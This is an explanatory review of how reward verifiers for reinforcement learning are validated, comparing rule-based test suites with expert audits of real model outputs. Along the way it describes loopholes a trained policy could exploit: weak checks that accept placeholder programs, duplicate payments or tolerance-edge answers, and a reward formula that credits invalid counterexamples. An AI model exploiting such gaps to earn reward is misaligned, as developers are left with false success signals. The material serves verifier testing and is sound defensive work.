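# Validating a Reward Verifier: Rule-Based Test Suites Compared with Expert Judgment on Real Outputs

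## What a reward verifier is, how it errs and two ways to check it

A reward verifier is a program, or sometimes a second model, that decides whether a language model's output earns reward in training. Verifiers are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on tasks whose results a machine can check, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the term RLVR. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a model trained to predict people's preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier.

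The verifier's verdicts determine what the model learns, even when they are wrong, so the verifier itself has to be checked. Some developers run it on cases written from rules, with the right verdict for each case fixed in advance. Others ask experts to judge real model outputs and compare those judgments with the verifier's verdicts. Judging how far to trust each method, and for which errors, is harder than it looks.

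### From verdict to training signal

The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a task and produces several outputs. The verifier accepts or rejects each one, usually as a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm then makes the accepted outputs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula from the common algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which weights each output by

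A = (r − m) / (s + ε)

where r is the output's own reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy produces eight outputs and the verifier accepts three. Then m is 0.375 and s about 0.48, so each accepted output gets a weight of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three accepted outputs is in fact wrong, it gets the same +1.29 as the other two. And if all eight receive the same verdict, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

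Verifiers come in three main kinds. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. If the reference is 1/2, a good checker also accepts 0.5, but one that only matches strings does not. An execution-based check runs the output. For instance, in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) restore a software project to its state before a known repair, ask the policy to make the repair, and give the reward if the project's tests then pass. A model judge is a language model that reads the response, often beside a reference answer, and assesses it. Model judges are more flexible than hand-written rules. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules struggle with pairs such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a language model can often recognise as equivalent.

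### False positives and false negatives

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts an incorrect output, which rewards the policy for being wrong, and a false negative when it rejects a correct output, which penalises the policy for being right. Neither error is rare, even in carefully built benchmarks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software issues, and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks in the cleaned-up version, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

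*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) provides real counts that illustrate these error rates. The team trained a small model to disprove false mathematical conjectures. The verifier was a separate Python program for each conjecture, which checked whether the model's proposed counterexample worked. One author with graduate-level training then independently judged a sample of 177 proposals, 101 accepted and 76 rejected by the verifier.

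| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 99 | 2 (false positives) | 101 |
| Verifier rejects | 2 (false negatives) | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, here 2 of 76, or 2.6 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 2 of 101, or 2.0 percent. The share of acceptances that are wrong is also 2 of 101 in this table, but only because the two kinds of error happen to be equally common, which makes the number of accepted outputs equal the number of correct ones.

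Papers use similar names for different error rates. Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0 percent, which is the share of acceptances that are wrong. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) also reports a "false-acceptance rate" of 2.0 percent, but this is a false-positive rate because it is the share of invalid cases that the verifier accepted (2 of 100).

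The difference can be large, because the share of acceptances that are wrong depends on how often the policy succeeds. In the study of scientific tasks, the verifier also rejected 2 of 100 valid cases, and Qwen3.8-Max passed 22.8 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. If both 2 percent error rates held for those attempts, about 7 percent of the passes would be spurious, more than three times the rate the paper reports. The share would be higher for a weaker model, because more of its attempts would fail and the verifier would wrongly accept some of them.

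Converting in the other direction is just as easy to get wrong. Zouak and colleagues sampled by verdict, so they chose how many accepted and rejected outputs to include. Calculating the verifier's false-positive rate in use therefore requires the share of all outputs it accepts, a. False positives make up a × 2/101 of all outputs and correct rejections make up (1 − a) × 74/76. The false-positive rate is the first share divided by the sum of the two. If the verifier accepts half of all outputs, the rate is 2.0 percent, but if it accepts nine in ten, the same audit results give 15.5 percent. The models in this study passed between a third and a half of the held-out problems, so the true rate is probably between 1 and 2 percent, if the sample is typical.

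Many papers report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of acceptances that are right, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. Huang and colleagues found precision above 99 percent in three popular mathematics checkers but an average recall of only 86 percent, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in seven. The high precision does not by itself determine the false-positive rate, for the reason just given.

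Both error rates matter for learning. On average a correct output earns a reward of one minus the false-negative rate, and an incorrect output earns the false-positive rate. The gap between them,

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

is known as Youden's index, and Gupta and Joshi show that it scales the training signal when errors depend on nothing but whether the output is correct. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness. Errors tied to some property of the output are another matter, since the policy can learn to produce that property, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found the results hard to predict from J or any other aggregate.

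### Where a wrong verdict comes from

A table of counts shows how often the verifier is wrong, but not why. The cause determines what needs repair and affects which validation method might find the fault.

The simplest case is an implementation error, where the verifier departs from its own written rules. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common configurations of mathematics checkers and found cases where a checker accepts an expression but rejects it when a full stop is added. No sensible rule about mathematical equality would depend on the full stop, and Xin scored each checker only on kinds of input it claims to handle.

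In a specification error, the verifier applies its rules correctly, but those rules do not test what the task requires. Zhang and colleagues, who study verifiers written by coding agents, describe an example from a task about finding damage in a plate. The verifier checked only that the submitted program had the right interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. A better verifier put damage at known points and checked whether the program found it.

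Sometimes the task itself is broken. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier can reject a correct answer even when it makes the comparison correctly. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, were wrong. A task can also be impossible as given. Zouak and colleagues made each of their false conjectures by deleting one assumption from a true theorem, but in one audited case the theorem stayed true without it. The model correctly answered that no counterexample existed, and the verifier rejected the answer because it required one.

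Finally, the verifier may return no verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. Researchers call the share of inputs that get a verdict its coverage. One checker that Xin tested returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of the correct answer variants, but all of those verdicts were right. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection would make these failures to finish look like wrong verdicts. It would also overstate the accuracy of a checker that crashes on wrong answers, since each crash would count as a correct rejection.

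These categories are useful, but some errors are hard to assign to just one. The checker with incomplete coverage also accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01 percent. That is an implementation error if its rule is "accept equal numbers", but a fault in the rule itself if the rule is "accept numbers within 0.01 percent". Another disputed case in the counterexample study is similar. The prompt showed the model a format that the verifier could not read, and a valid answer in that format failed. The study attributes the failure to the format description rather than the verifier, which is a fair diagnosis of the code, but the policy still loses its reward for a valid answer.

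Two reviewers can agree that a task is defective but disagree about what is wrong with it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used one language model to sort training tasks into eight categories, including "verifier too weak", "verifier contradicts the instruction" and "missing files", and a second model to classify 120 of those tasks without seeing the first model's labels. The models chose the same category for only 22.5 percent of the 120 tasks, but they agreed on whether a task was sound or defective for 83.3 percent. They chose different categories partly because one task can have several faults, so different labels don't necessarily mean that either model misread the task.

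### Written rules and expert judgment as standards

A test suite validates a verifier with cases written from rules, each with a verdict fixed before anyone runs the verifier. The written rule is the standard of correctness. In the most clear-cut version, the cases are certified, meaning that the verdict follows from how the author built the case and nobody has to judge it. For example, Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its mathematical meaning, so a checker that rejects the rewritten answer has definitely produced a false negative. If a rewrite does change the meaning, such as by adding one to the number, a checker that accepts it has definitely produced a false positive.

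The labels of constructed cases are not always that certain. For software tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the known good patch, an empty patch, and the good patch with one of its added lines removed. The last should fail, but a program can sometimes still work without the line. The team settled by hand every case where the verdict contradicted the intended label, so the method still involved a little human judgment.

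An expert audit uses outputs that models actually produced. People competent in the field judge whether each output is correct, preferably without seeing the verifier's verdict. The auditors then check the verifier's verdicts against these judgments. The review of 177 counterexamples is an audit of this kind.

Several common practices look like expert audits but measure something else. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026), ten domain experts reviewed a verifier's rules but never looked at model outputs. Their approval is evidence about whether the rules are scientifically plausible, but it doesn't establish the verifier's error rate. The auditors in *POSEIDON* (2026) worked without access to the automatic verifier's scores, which is good practice, but they examined 600 training environments rather than the outputs of a model trained in them. Huang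 and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses and then had two people check 200 of the labels. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.933 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but the standard in that study is still mostly GPT-4o's judgment.

Two other terms are also easy to confuse. A rule-based verifier checks outputs using hand-written rules, as a mathematics checker does. A rule-based test suite tests a verifier of any kind, including a model judge. Experts can audit a rule-based verifier too, as they did for the counterexamples. The terms are even easier to confuse in code, where the verifier itself often consists of unit tests. The "suite" in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a collection of unit tests used to assign reward, so it is the verifier that needs checking.

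People who favour test suites value knowing the correct verdict for each case in advance. They can also choose the cases, for example by writing a thousand that use a notation rarely found in ordinary outputs, or by changing one detail at a time until the verifier's behaviour changes. When the verifier fails, the case usually points to the reason.

Those who favour expert audits reply that the rule itself may be wrong, in which case a test derived from it will be wrong too. They also want to check the verifier on outputs the policy actually produces, including odd ones that nobody thought to write a test for. Zouak and colleagues abandoned a hand-written test suite partly for these reasons. Their verifiers used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the instances that arose, and the reward depended on the decision to accept or reject. Audits take up experts' time, which keeps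 samples small. The Qwen Team, writing about sources of reward rather than validation, describe the same trade-off: unit tests are easy to run at scale but cover only a small part of what people want, while expert review is faithful but does not scale.

Both camps can be right about different verifiers. Much depends on whether a verifier's errors come mostly from failing to follow sound rules or from problems in the rules and tasks themselves, and a developer seldom knows which before checking.

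## The case for test suites written from rules

Test suites work best for errors that a written rule can identify in advance. A developer states the rule, derives cases the verifier should accept and cases it should reject, runs the verifier on all of them, and sorts the failures by cause. Choosing the cases and sorting the failures require the most skill.

### Building a suite

In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles requests from airline and bank customers, the rule for many tasks is simply that the run must leave the database in the same state as the reference solution does. Zhang and colleagues derived test cases mechanically from the reference solutions to 146 of the benchmark's tasks. The table lists the usual kinds of test case and includes some examples from mathematics.

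| Kind of case | Example | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known good solution | The reference solution itself | Accept |
| Known bad solution | A run that does nothing | Reject |
| Rewrite that preserves meaning | An extra read-only query, or 0.5 for 1/2 | Accept |
| Change that alters meaning | One required step left out, or 3/2 for 1/2 | Reject |
| Just inside a permitted error of 1 percent | 100.9 for 100 | Accept |
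| Just outside it | 101.1 for 100 | Reject |

On 89 of the 146 tasks, the official verifier gave the required verdict every time. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, meaning a run with one step missing or one value slightly off. On those 33 tasks, it caught an average of only 53 percent of the near misses. On the last 24 tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an empty run also passes the database comparison. For 23 of those, the verifier had nothing else to check, so it gave the empty run full marks.

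The suite also needs testing. Besides settling mismatches by hand, Zhang and colleagues required every suite to include cases the verifier accepts and cases it rejects, since a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a suite of only wrong solutions. They also deleted one check from the verifier to see whether any case exposed the deletion. Testing a suite with deliberate faults like this is called mutation testing.

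*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger suite for grading verifiers that language models write. It has 4,993 cases for 222 tasks, made up of 1,566 correct solutions, many of them alternatives to the reference solution, and 3,427 wrong ones, including deliberate attacks on the verifier. Before grading any model, the team screened the source benchmarks' official verifiers and dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of defects. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

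### Four mathematics checkers

Mathematics suits this method because mathematical rules determine whether two answers are equal. Xin uses metamorphic testing, a technique for testing programs when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of x still knows that it equals the sine of π − x, so a program that returns different values for the two has a fault. In Xin's version, a checker must accept any rewriting of the reference answer that keeps its meaning.

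The suite applies 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers. Most of the answers come from standard mathematics datasets, but 2,000 are synthetic, added to test sets and intervals, which make up only 0.1 percent of the answers in the datasets. Xin ran four checker configurations on the results and collected 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the configurations use Math-Verify, an open-source library. One reads LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas, and the other reads plain expressions. The third configuration normalizes answers and compares them as strings. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra with the Python package SymPy.

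| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9 percent of the equivalent pairs. A paper that reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting therefore omits an important detail.

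Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0 percent of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1 percent in the plain setting. According to earlier documentation, one evaluation tool accepted about 94 percent of its own reference answers and missed the rest because LaTeX is difficult to parse. Xin's breakdown suggests that these checkers, at least, could be repaired much more easily by removing stray full stops and line breaks before comparing answers.

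The 93.0 percent figure depends on the mix of cases, though. Whitespace and punctuation variants made up about half of the equivalent answers, 15,704 of 31,266, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2 percent of them. It rejected rewritten sets at nearly the same rate, 37.5 percent, but there were only 634 of those, so they produced 3.8 percent of the failures. A developer whose tasks ask for sets has as much reason to worry about them as about whitespace and punctuation. Xin warns that real outputs do not contain the variants at equal rates, and the rejection rate within each category is safer to apply elsewhere.

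Counting coverage separately from rejection shows that all of the cascade's lost points came from failures to finish. It returned nothing for sets or for fractions not in lowest terms. Loosening its equality test would not have helped, because the program never reached that test. The string comparison, by contrast, always finishes but loses points by wrongly rejecting answers.

### Cases at the edge of a tolerance

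The cascade is also the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000, a fault that an average hides. Its numerical step accepts an answer a for a reference g when

|a − g| ≤ 0.0001 × |g|.

If the answer is too large by one, the left side is 1, and the condition holds when the reference g is at least 10,000. For a reference of 9,999, the permitted difference is 0.9999, so the cascade rejects 10,000. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001. For a reference of 50,000, it accepts any answer within 5.

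Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The false-positive rate on these cases was therefore 16.0 percent, the share of large references in the suite. The rate would be near zero on a dataset of school problems with small answers and could be near 100 percent on one about city populations. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

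Someone who has read the rule can write test cases on both sides of the threshold and find the fault in seconds. But the labels are certain only if the task requires an exact whole number. For a measured length, an error of 0.01 percent may be acceptable.

Tolerances cause more trouble when the checker compares thousands of numbers at once. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines KernelBench, which tests GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Its checker allows an absolute error of 0.01 in each output value. One task turns 393,216 numbers into shares that add up to one, so the average correct value is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is about four thousand times that average, so a kernel that computes nothing useful can pass.

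Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels and kept only the faults that at least one valid input exposed, which left 7,384 programs certified as wrong. The official checker missed 16.9 percent of them. It missed 8.7 percent of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6 percent of the precision faults. A developer who validated this checker with a handful of arithmetic mistakes would have thought it more reliable than it is.

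Harsher test inputs, the obvious remedy, can make the labels wrong. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, and extreme inputs can push this difference past the tolerance. Du and colleagues' reconstruction of a published fuzzing method rejected correct kernels 107 times. They avoided this mistake in their own suite by first confirming that the correct kernel passed on each input.

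### Fuzzing with a stricter verifier beside the first

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed or odd. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed pairs of verifiers for mathematics, small Python programs and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Ray planted common programming mistakes in one verifier of each pair, such as taking the first number in a response as its answer. The other verifier applied stricter checks.

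Over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted on average 83.2 percent of the incorrect mathematics answers, 86.9 percent of the incorrect tool calls and 55.7 percent of the incorrect programs. The stricter ones accepted none. Ray chose both the mistakes and the cases, so these rates don't show how often verifiers in real use go wrong. Comparing the two verifiers is useful mainly because each case that only the faulty one accepts points to a missing check.

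Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. In one set of 120 incorrect mathematics answers, the original verifier accepted 100. Requiring a clearly marked final answer brought this down to 28. A check for contradictory final answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison rejected the last 28. A developer could use such a sequence to decide which repairs to keep, but the order matters, because the check for contradictions might have caught something if Ray had added it first.

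In a test of existing software on 100 generated mathematics answers, Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled incorrect, while a stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none. But the stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, though the stricter checker might still reject correct answers during training if the policy writes them in a format missing from those 40.

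The 10 accepted answers were wrong under Ray's rules because they gave the right value in ordinary prose, without the required marked final answer. A developer who cares only about the value would call the same 10 acceptances correct. Ray describes the result as a mismatch between two sets of accepted formats, which seems right.

A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 incorrect calls, a false-positive rate of zero, but it had failed to read any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so only the validator's coverage, which was also zero, showed the problem. Ray's main experiments on tool calls and programs also lacked correct cases, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored as well as the strict ones.

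### Wrong end states behind correct-looking results

When a model acts inside software, it can do what the user asked and also change something else. Abrich (2026) built test cases for this problem in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment services and music players, and WorkArena sets office tasks in a web browser. Abrich edited correct runs to leave out work, enter a wrong value or add an unrequested change. Before the verifier gave its verdict, a separate program read the stored data to establish what each edit had done.

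Both verifiers handled missing and wrong work well. AppWorld's rejected all 168 such runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the omission was harmless because the field Abrich left out held the requested value by default.

To introduce an unrequested change, Abrich repeated the last write, the final action that changes stored data, in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of those, the repeat added no further write that the separate program could count, so Abrich left them unconfirmed. The other six were confirmed false positives from two task templates. In one, the agent sent a coworker the same payment request twice, and in the other, it added the same song to the queue twice. The tests checked that the expected records existed but not how many there were.

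When called once after the form was submitted, WorkArena's verifier accepted all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field. The benchmark has a check for extra fields, but it relies on evidence stored in the web page that is usually gone by the time the verifier runs. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons, so the 36 runs can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark.

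These faults would be hard to find by reading what the agent reported, since the only sign of them is in the saved data. Auditing ordinary outputs might not reveal them either. AppWorld's published baseline runs include 249 that created a payment request, and 29 of them repeated the call. All 29 failed, mostly for other reasons, so an expert who audited all 89 passing runs would have found no duplicate. The baseline runs come from different tasks than the two faulty templates, so an audit of runs from those templates might have done better.

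Abrich then repaired the tests by adding one count per AppWorld template and ran them on the same cases. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of the 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected.

Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the faulty payment template, and under their reward formulas a run that makes a duplicate payment would earn the same reward as a correct run. Abrich did not train a model, so it is still unknown whether a policy would learn to make duplicate payments.

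### How far the advantages hold

These studies support much of the case for test suites. A computer can check hundreds of thousands of rewrites such as Xin's, and people writing a suite can target rare cases directly. If one answer in a thousand is a set, a random sample of 177 outputs, the size of the counterexample audit, would contain no sets about 84 percent of the time. Once the suite exists, rerunning it after every change to the verifier takes almost no effort.

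However, a label is less certain for an edited workflow than for a full stop added to an equation, where it is beyond doubt, because some workflow edits do no harm, as the omissions in WorkArena show. For the scientific tasks in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, human annotators later agreed with 98 percent of 200 labels that came from planted changes. Harmful and harmless changes are harder to tell apart in large automated runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) planted 17,857 changes in workflows that span several applications, and 5,929 of them were not flagged. In each of those cases, the verifier may have missed an error or the change may have been harmless.

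A large number of test cases also provides less evidence than the count suggests. Abrich used several variants of each task, and in 107 of 109 groups all the variants received the same verdict, so three variants are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Similarly, the narrow confidence intervals around Xin's rates show how precisely Xin measured each checker on this suite, not how it would behave on another.

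The most serious objection is that a suite covers only what its author thought of. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) gives an example. Its suite tested software that rebuilds a chat window from messages arriving over several channels, rather than a reward verifier, but it had the usual structure. It also passed the usual validation by accepting a correct version of the software and rejecting one full of faults. Yet the suite also accepted a version with a single safeguard removed, because a second safeguard hid the effect on every test input.

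Xu and Tao added a check for that fault and froze the suite. They then asked an outsider, who knew the titles of the checks but had not seen the test inputs, to specify ten new faults. The suite caught five. Three of the others made no difference on any input in the suite, and two corrupted internal data that no check examined. Xu and Tao added inputs for the gaps and then caught the five missed faults. They rightly don't count this as a second measurement, because they already knew the faults when they repaired the suite. The same caution applies when a verifier passes a suite that its developer used to fix it. The original five out of ten also doesn't show how often the suite would catch naturally occurring faults, since the outsider was trying to get past it.

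More tests from the same author may not help. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers written by a language model, chosen because they rejected valid solutions. For eight of them, the model's own tests used only solutions that the faulty check allowed. In one software task, the verifier prohibited changes to certain files without good reason, and none of the test solutions changed those files. The verifier and the tests relied on the same mistaken assumption. Abrich's results may have a milder form of this bias, as he chose his edits after reading the verifiers' source code and says that the pattern of faults partly reflects where he looked.

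The list of formats that a verifier ought to accept, which Xin calls its contract, is also a judgment. Xin scored each checker only on the formats in its contract, so the four acceptance rates do not all come from the same cases. The string comparison was scored on 28,570 cases, the plain setting of Math-Verify on 22,953, and the other two on 31,266. If the excluded cases are added back at the rejection rates Xin publishes for them, the string comparison falls from 95.2 to about 87.0 percent and the plain setting from 53.8 to about 41.7. The cascade, at 87.3 percent, is then narrowly ahead. Xin's way of counting is fair to the programmer, who never promised to support sets. But a policy that writes a correct set still loses its reward if the checker rejects it, so a developer choosing a verifier for training probably wants the rates that include the excluded cases.

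Using a stricter verifier as the standard doesn't solve the problem. Ray calls the stricter verifier a proxy for correctness and says its zero false positives hold only for the generated cases. If both verifiers in a pair share a wrong assumption, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that their own suites show only that a verifier can separate the solutions they built, not every solution an agent might produce.

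## The case for expert judgment on real outputs

An expert who judges real outputs doesn't rely on the rules behind the verifier, so the expert can expose an assumption that the verifier and its test suite share. But experts also make mistakes, and small differences in how they work can change the result a lot.

### Running an audit

If a policy succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts, a random sample of 200 outputs will contain only about ten successes and probably not many more acceptances, which is too few to study false positives. Auditors therefore sample by verdict, drawing perhaps 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs at random. They also record how many outputs the verifier accepted and rejected in total, because they need those counts to estimate its error rates across all the policy's outputs.

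They then shuffle the two groups together and remove every sign of the verdict. The expert gets the task, the whole output and any evidence of what the policy did, such as screenshots or saved data. Withholding the reference answer at first is sensible, because a wrong reference could lead the expert into the same mistake as the verifier.

The expert uses written guidelines to judge whether each output does what the task asks. The expert also needs labels besides "correct" and "incorrect" for cases where the task is impossible or the evidence doesn't settle the question. Otherwise the auditors will blame the verifier or the policy for faults in the task or the evidence.

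A second expert should judge at least part of the sample without seeing the first expert's answers. The auditors calculate how often the two agree before settling any differences by discussion, a vote or a third opinion, because settling them first would inflate the agreement rate.

Finally, the auditors uncover the verdicts and trace each mismatch to its source, so that the developer learns what to repair as well as the error rate. They rerun the verifier, read the code that made the decision, and check the reference answer and the instructions the policy received. The cause may be an implementation error, a specification error, a broken task or a mistake by the expert.

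### 177 judgments on counterexamples

The audit of the counterexample verifiers follows most of these steps. A simple example shows how such a verifier works. The claim that no even number greater than 2 is prime becomes false if someone deletes "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. The verifier would return one true-or-false value for each remaining assumption (is the number even?) and one for the failure of the conclusion (is it prime?). It accepts a proposal only if every value is true, so it accepts 2 but rejects 4, which isn't prime, and 3, which isn't even.

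Zouak and colleagues had good reason to check the 4,707 verifiers, because a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all of them. They drew the 177 proposals from test problems that the policy had not trained on, using models from three training configurations and four random seeds. Of these proposals, 58 were on group theory and only 15 on real analysis. The author who judged them confirmed the verifiers' verdicts on 173, or 97.7 percent.

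The verifier wrongly accepted two proposals. One was an object that met the remaining assumptions, but the conclusion still held for it, so it wasn't a counterexample. In the other, the model failed to construct a proper field, which is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, as with fractions.

The other two disputes concern rejections, one involving the conjecture that was still true and the other involving the valid counterexample in a format the verifier could not read. A second language model had written the format descriptions, and its description for that problem used the name "Matrix", but the verifier recognised only "sympy.Matrix".

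The team dropped their hand-written test suite because the verifiers' incomplete shortcuts make judging the source code slow and largely subjective. That is a good reason not to grade the verifiers by reading their code, but it isn't by itself a reason to drop tests of behaviour, which don't involve judging the code. For the conjecture about even numbers, a tester can submit 2, 3 and 4 and check the verdicts. The team already had the start of such a suite, since 2,389 of the conjectures came with a known counterexample that the verifier accepted.

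The shortcuts do cause a problem for tests, though. A tester might submit an enormous object that defeats a shortcut but that no policy would ever propose, and the developer would learn little about training from the failure. Writing several good cases for each of 4,707 verifiers would also take a lot of work. An audit avoids both problems because it covers only proposals the policy made. But an audit of 177 proposals can cover at most 177 verifiers, fewer than 4 percent of the total.

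Those verifiers also came from test problems that all had a confirmed counterexample, whereas 2,318 of the 3,506 problems used in reinforcement learning had none. Conjectures that are still true may well be more common among those 2,318, in which case the audit understates how many training tasks were broken.

Zouak and colleagues say that they traced no case to an incorrect verifier. This is fair for the two mistaken rejections, where the faults lay in the format description and the conjecture, but it is hard to reconcile with the acceptance of an object for which the conclusion held. The verifier could accept that proposal only by finding that the conclusion failed. Unless the author misjudged the case, the verifier either checked the conclusion incorrectly or checked something other than the stated conclusion. The team may regard a failed shortcut as a limitation rather than an error,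 but they defended the shortcuts as correct on the cases that arise, and this case arose. The acceptance of the malformed field also suggests a missing check. Both acceptances are false positives, which a policy can learn to exploit, so their causes matter more than their small number suggests.

The number of mistaken rejections is partly a matter of judgment. Several of the 74 rejections that the author confirmed had correct mathematics and faulty Python, again including "Matrix" for "sympy.Matrix". The author left written notes on only 9 of the 76 rejections, so the exact number of such cases is unknown. The team counted one "Matrix" failure against the pipeline because the format description was misleading, and counted the others as correct rejections. But the team's published sample description for linear algebra also shows a plain "Matrix", so the same bad instruction may have caused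 some of the others. A developer who wants to reward sound mathematics would probably count every rejection of correct mathematics as a false negative.

### When the audited verdict is not the reward

Zouak and colleagues audited decisions to accept or reject because, they say, the reward depends on those decisions. But the simpler of the two rewards they tried, which they call sparse, follows a different rule, at least as they write it. With its weights filled in, the equation reduces to

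r = q − (1 − v)

where q is 1 if the conclusion fails for the proposed object and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the verifier could read the proposal and 0 otherwise. The remaining assumptions have dropped out. In the example about even numbers, the answer 3 would earn the full reward of 1 because it is prime, even though it isn't even. The team's other reward gives partial credit for assumptions, so 3 would earn 0.75 and 2 would earn 1.

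Outputs like this are common. On the test problems, the policy trained with the sparse reward made the conclusion fail in 59 percent of its answers, but only 50 percent of its answers were valid counterexamples. Under the equation, about 15 percent of the rewarded answers would therefore be invalid, and about 18 percent of the invalid answers would earn full reward. The auditor found two invalid proposals among 101 acceptances, and this looser rule would have produced at least about 15, so the audited verdict was almost certainly the stricter one, which also checks the assumptions. The audit therefore supports the success rates in the paper but is weak evidence about the sparse reward.

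The two tasks that led to the mistaken rejections also look worse under this equation. A valid counterexample that the verifier can't read earns −1, while a readable answer that doesn't contradict the conclusion earns 0. If a conjecture is still true, the right answer earns 0, and the only way to earn 1 is to propose an object that breaks an assumption. Zouak and colleagues count such proposals as failures on the test set, and their training code may include a check that the equation leaves out. Still, anyone planning an audit should first confirm that the verdict under review is the one that sets the reward.

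### Failed runs on five computer-use benchmarks

Computer-use agents are models that operate a web browser or desktop much as a person would. Scripts usually judge whether an agent has succeeded by checking the final answer, the page or the saved state, and developers can use the same scripts as reward verifiers. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that such scripts had marked as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts wrong (15.3 percent). Sixteen were false negatives (10.7 percent of all runs), and seven came from broken tasks (4.7 percent).

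Two language models first labelled every run as a genuine failure, a wrongly rejected success, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the label or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. No person checked the other 46 runs, for which the team used the label both models had given.

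| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of common websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office forms) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
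| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena's verifier rejected a run in which the agent correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find. OSWorld's checks missed valid ways of doing a task, and one of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests designed to keep out bots.

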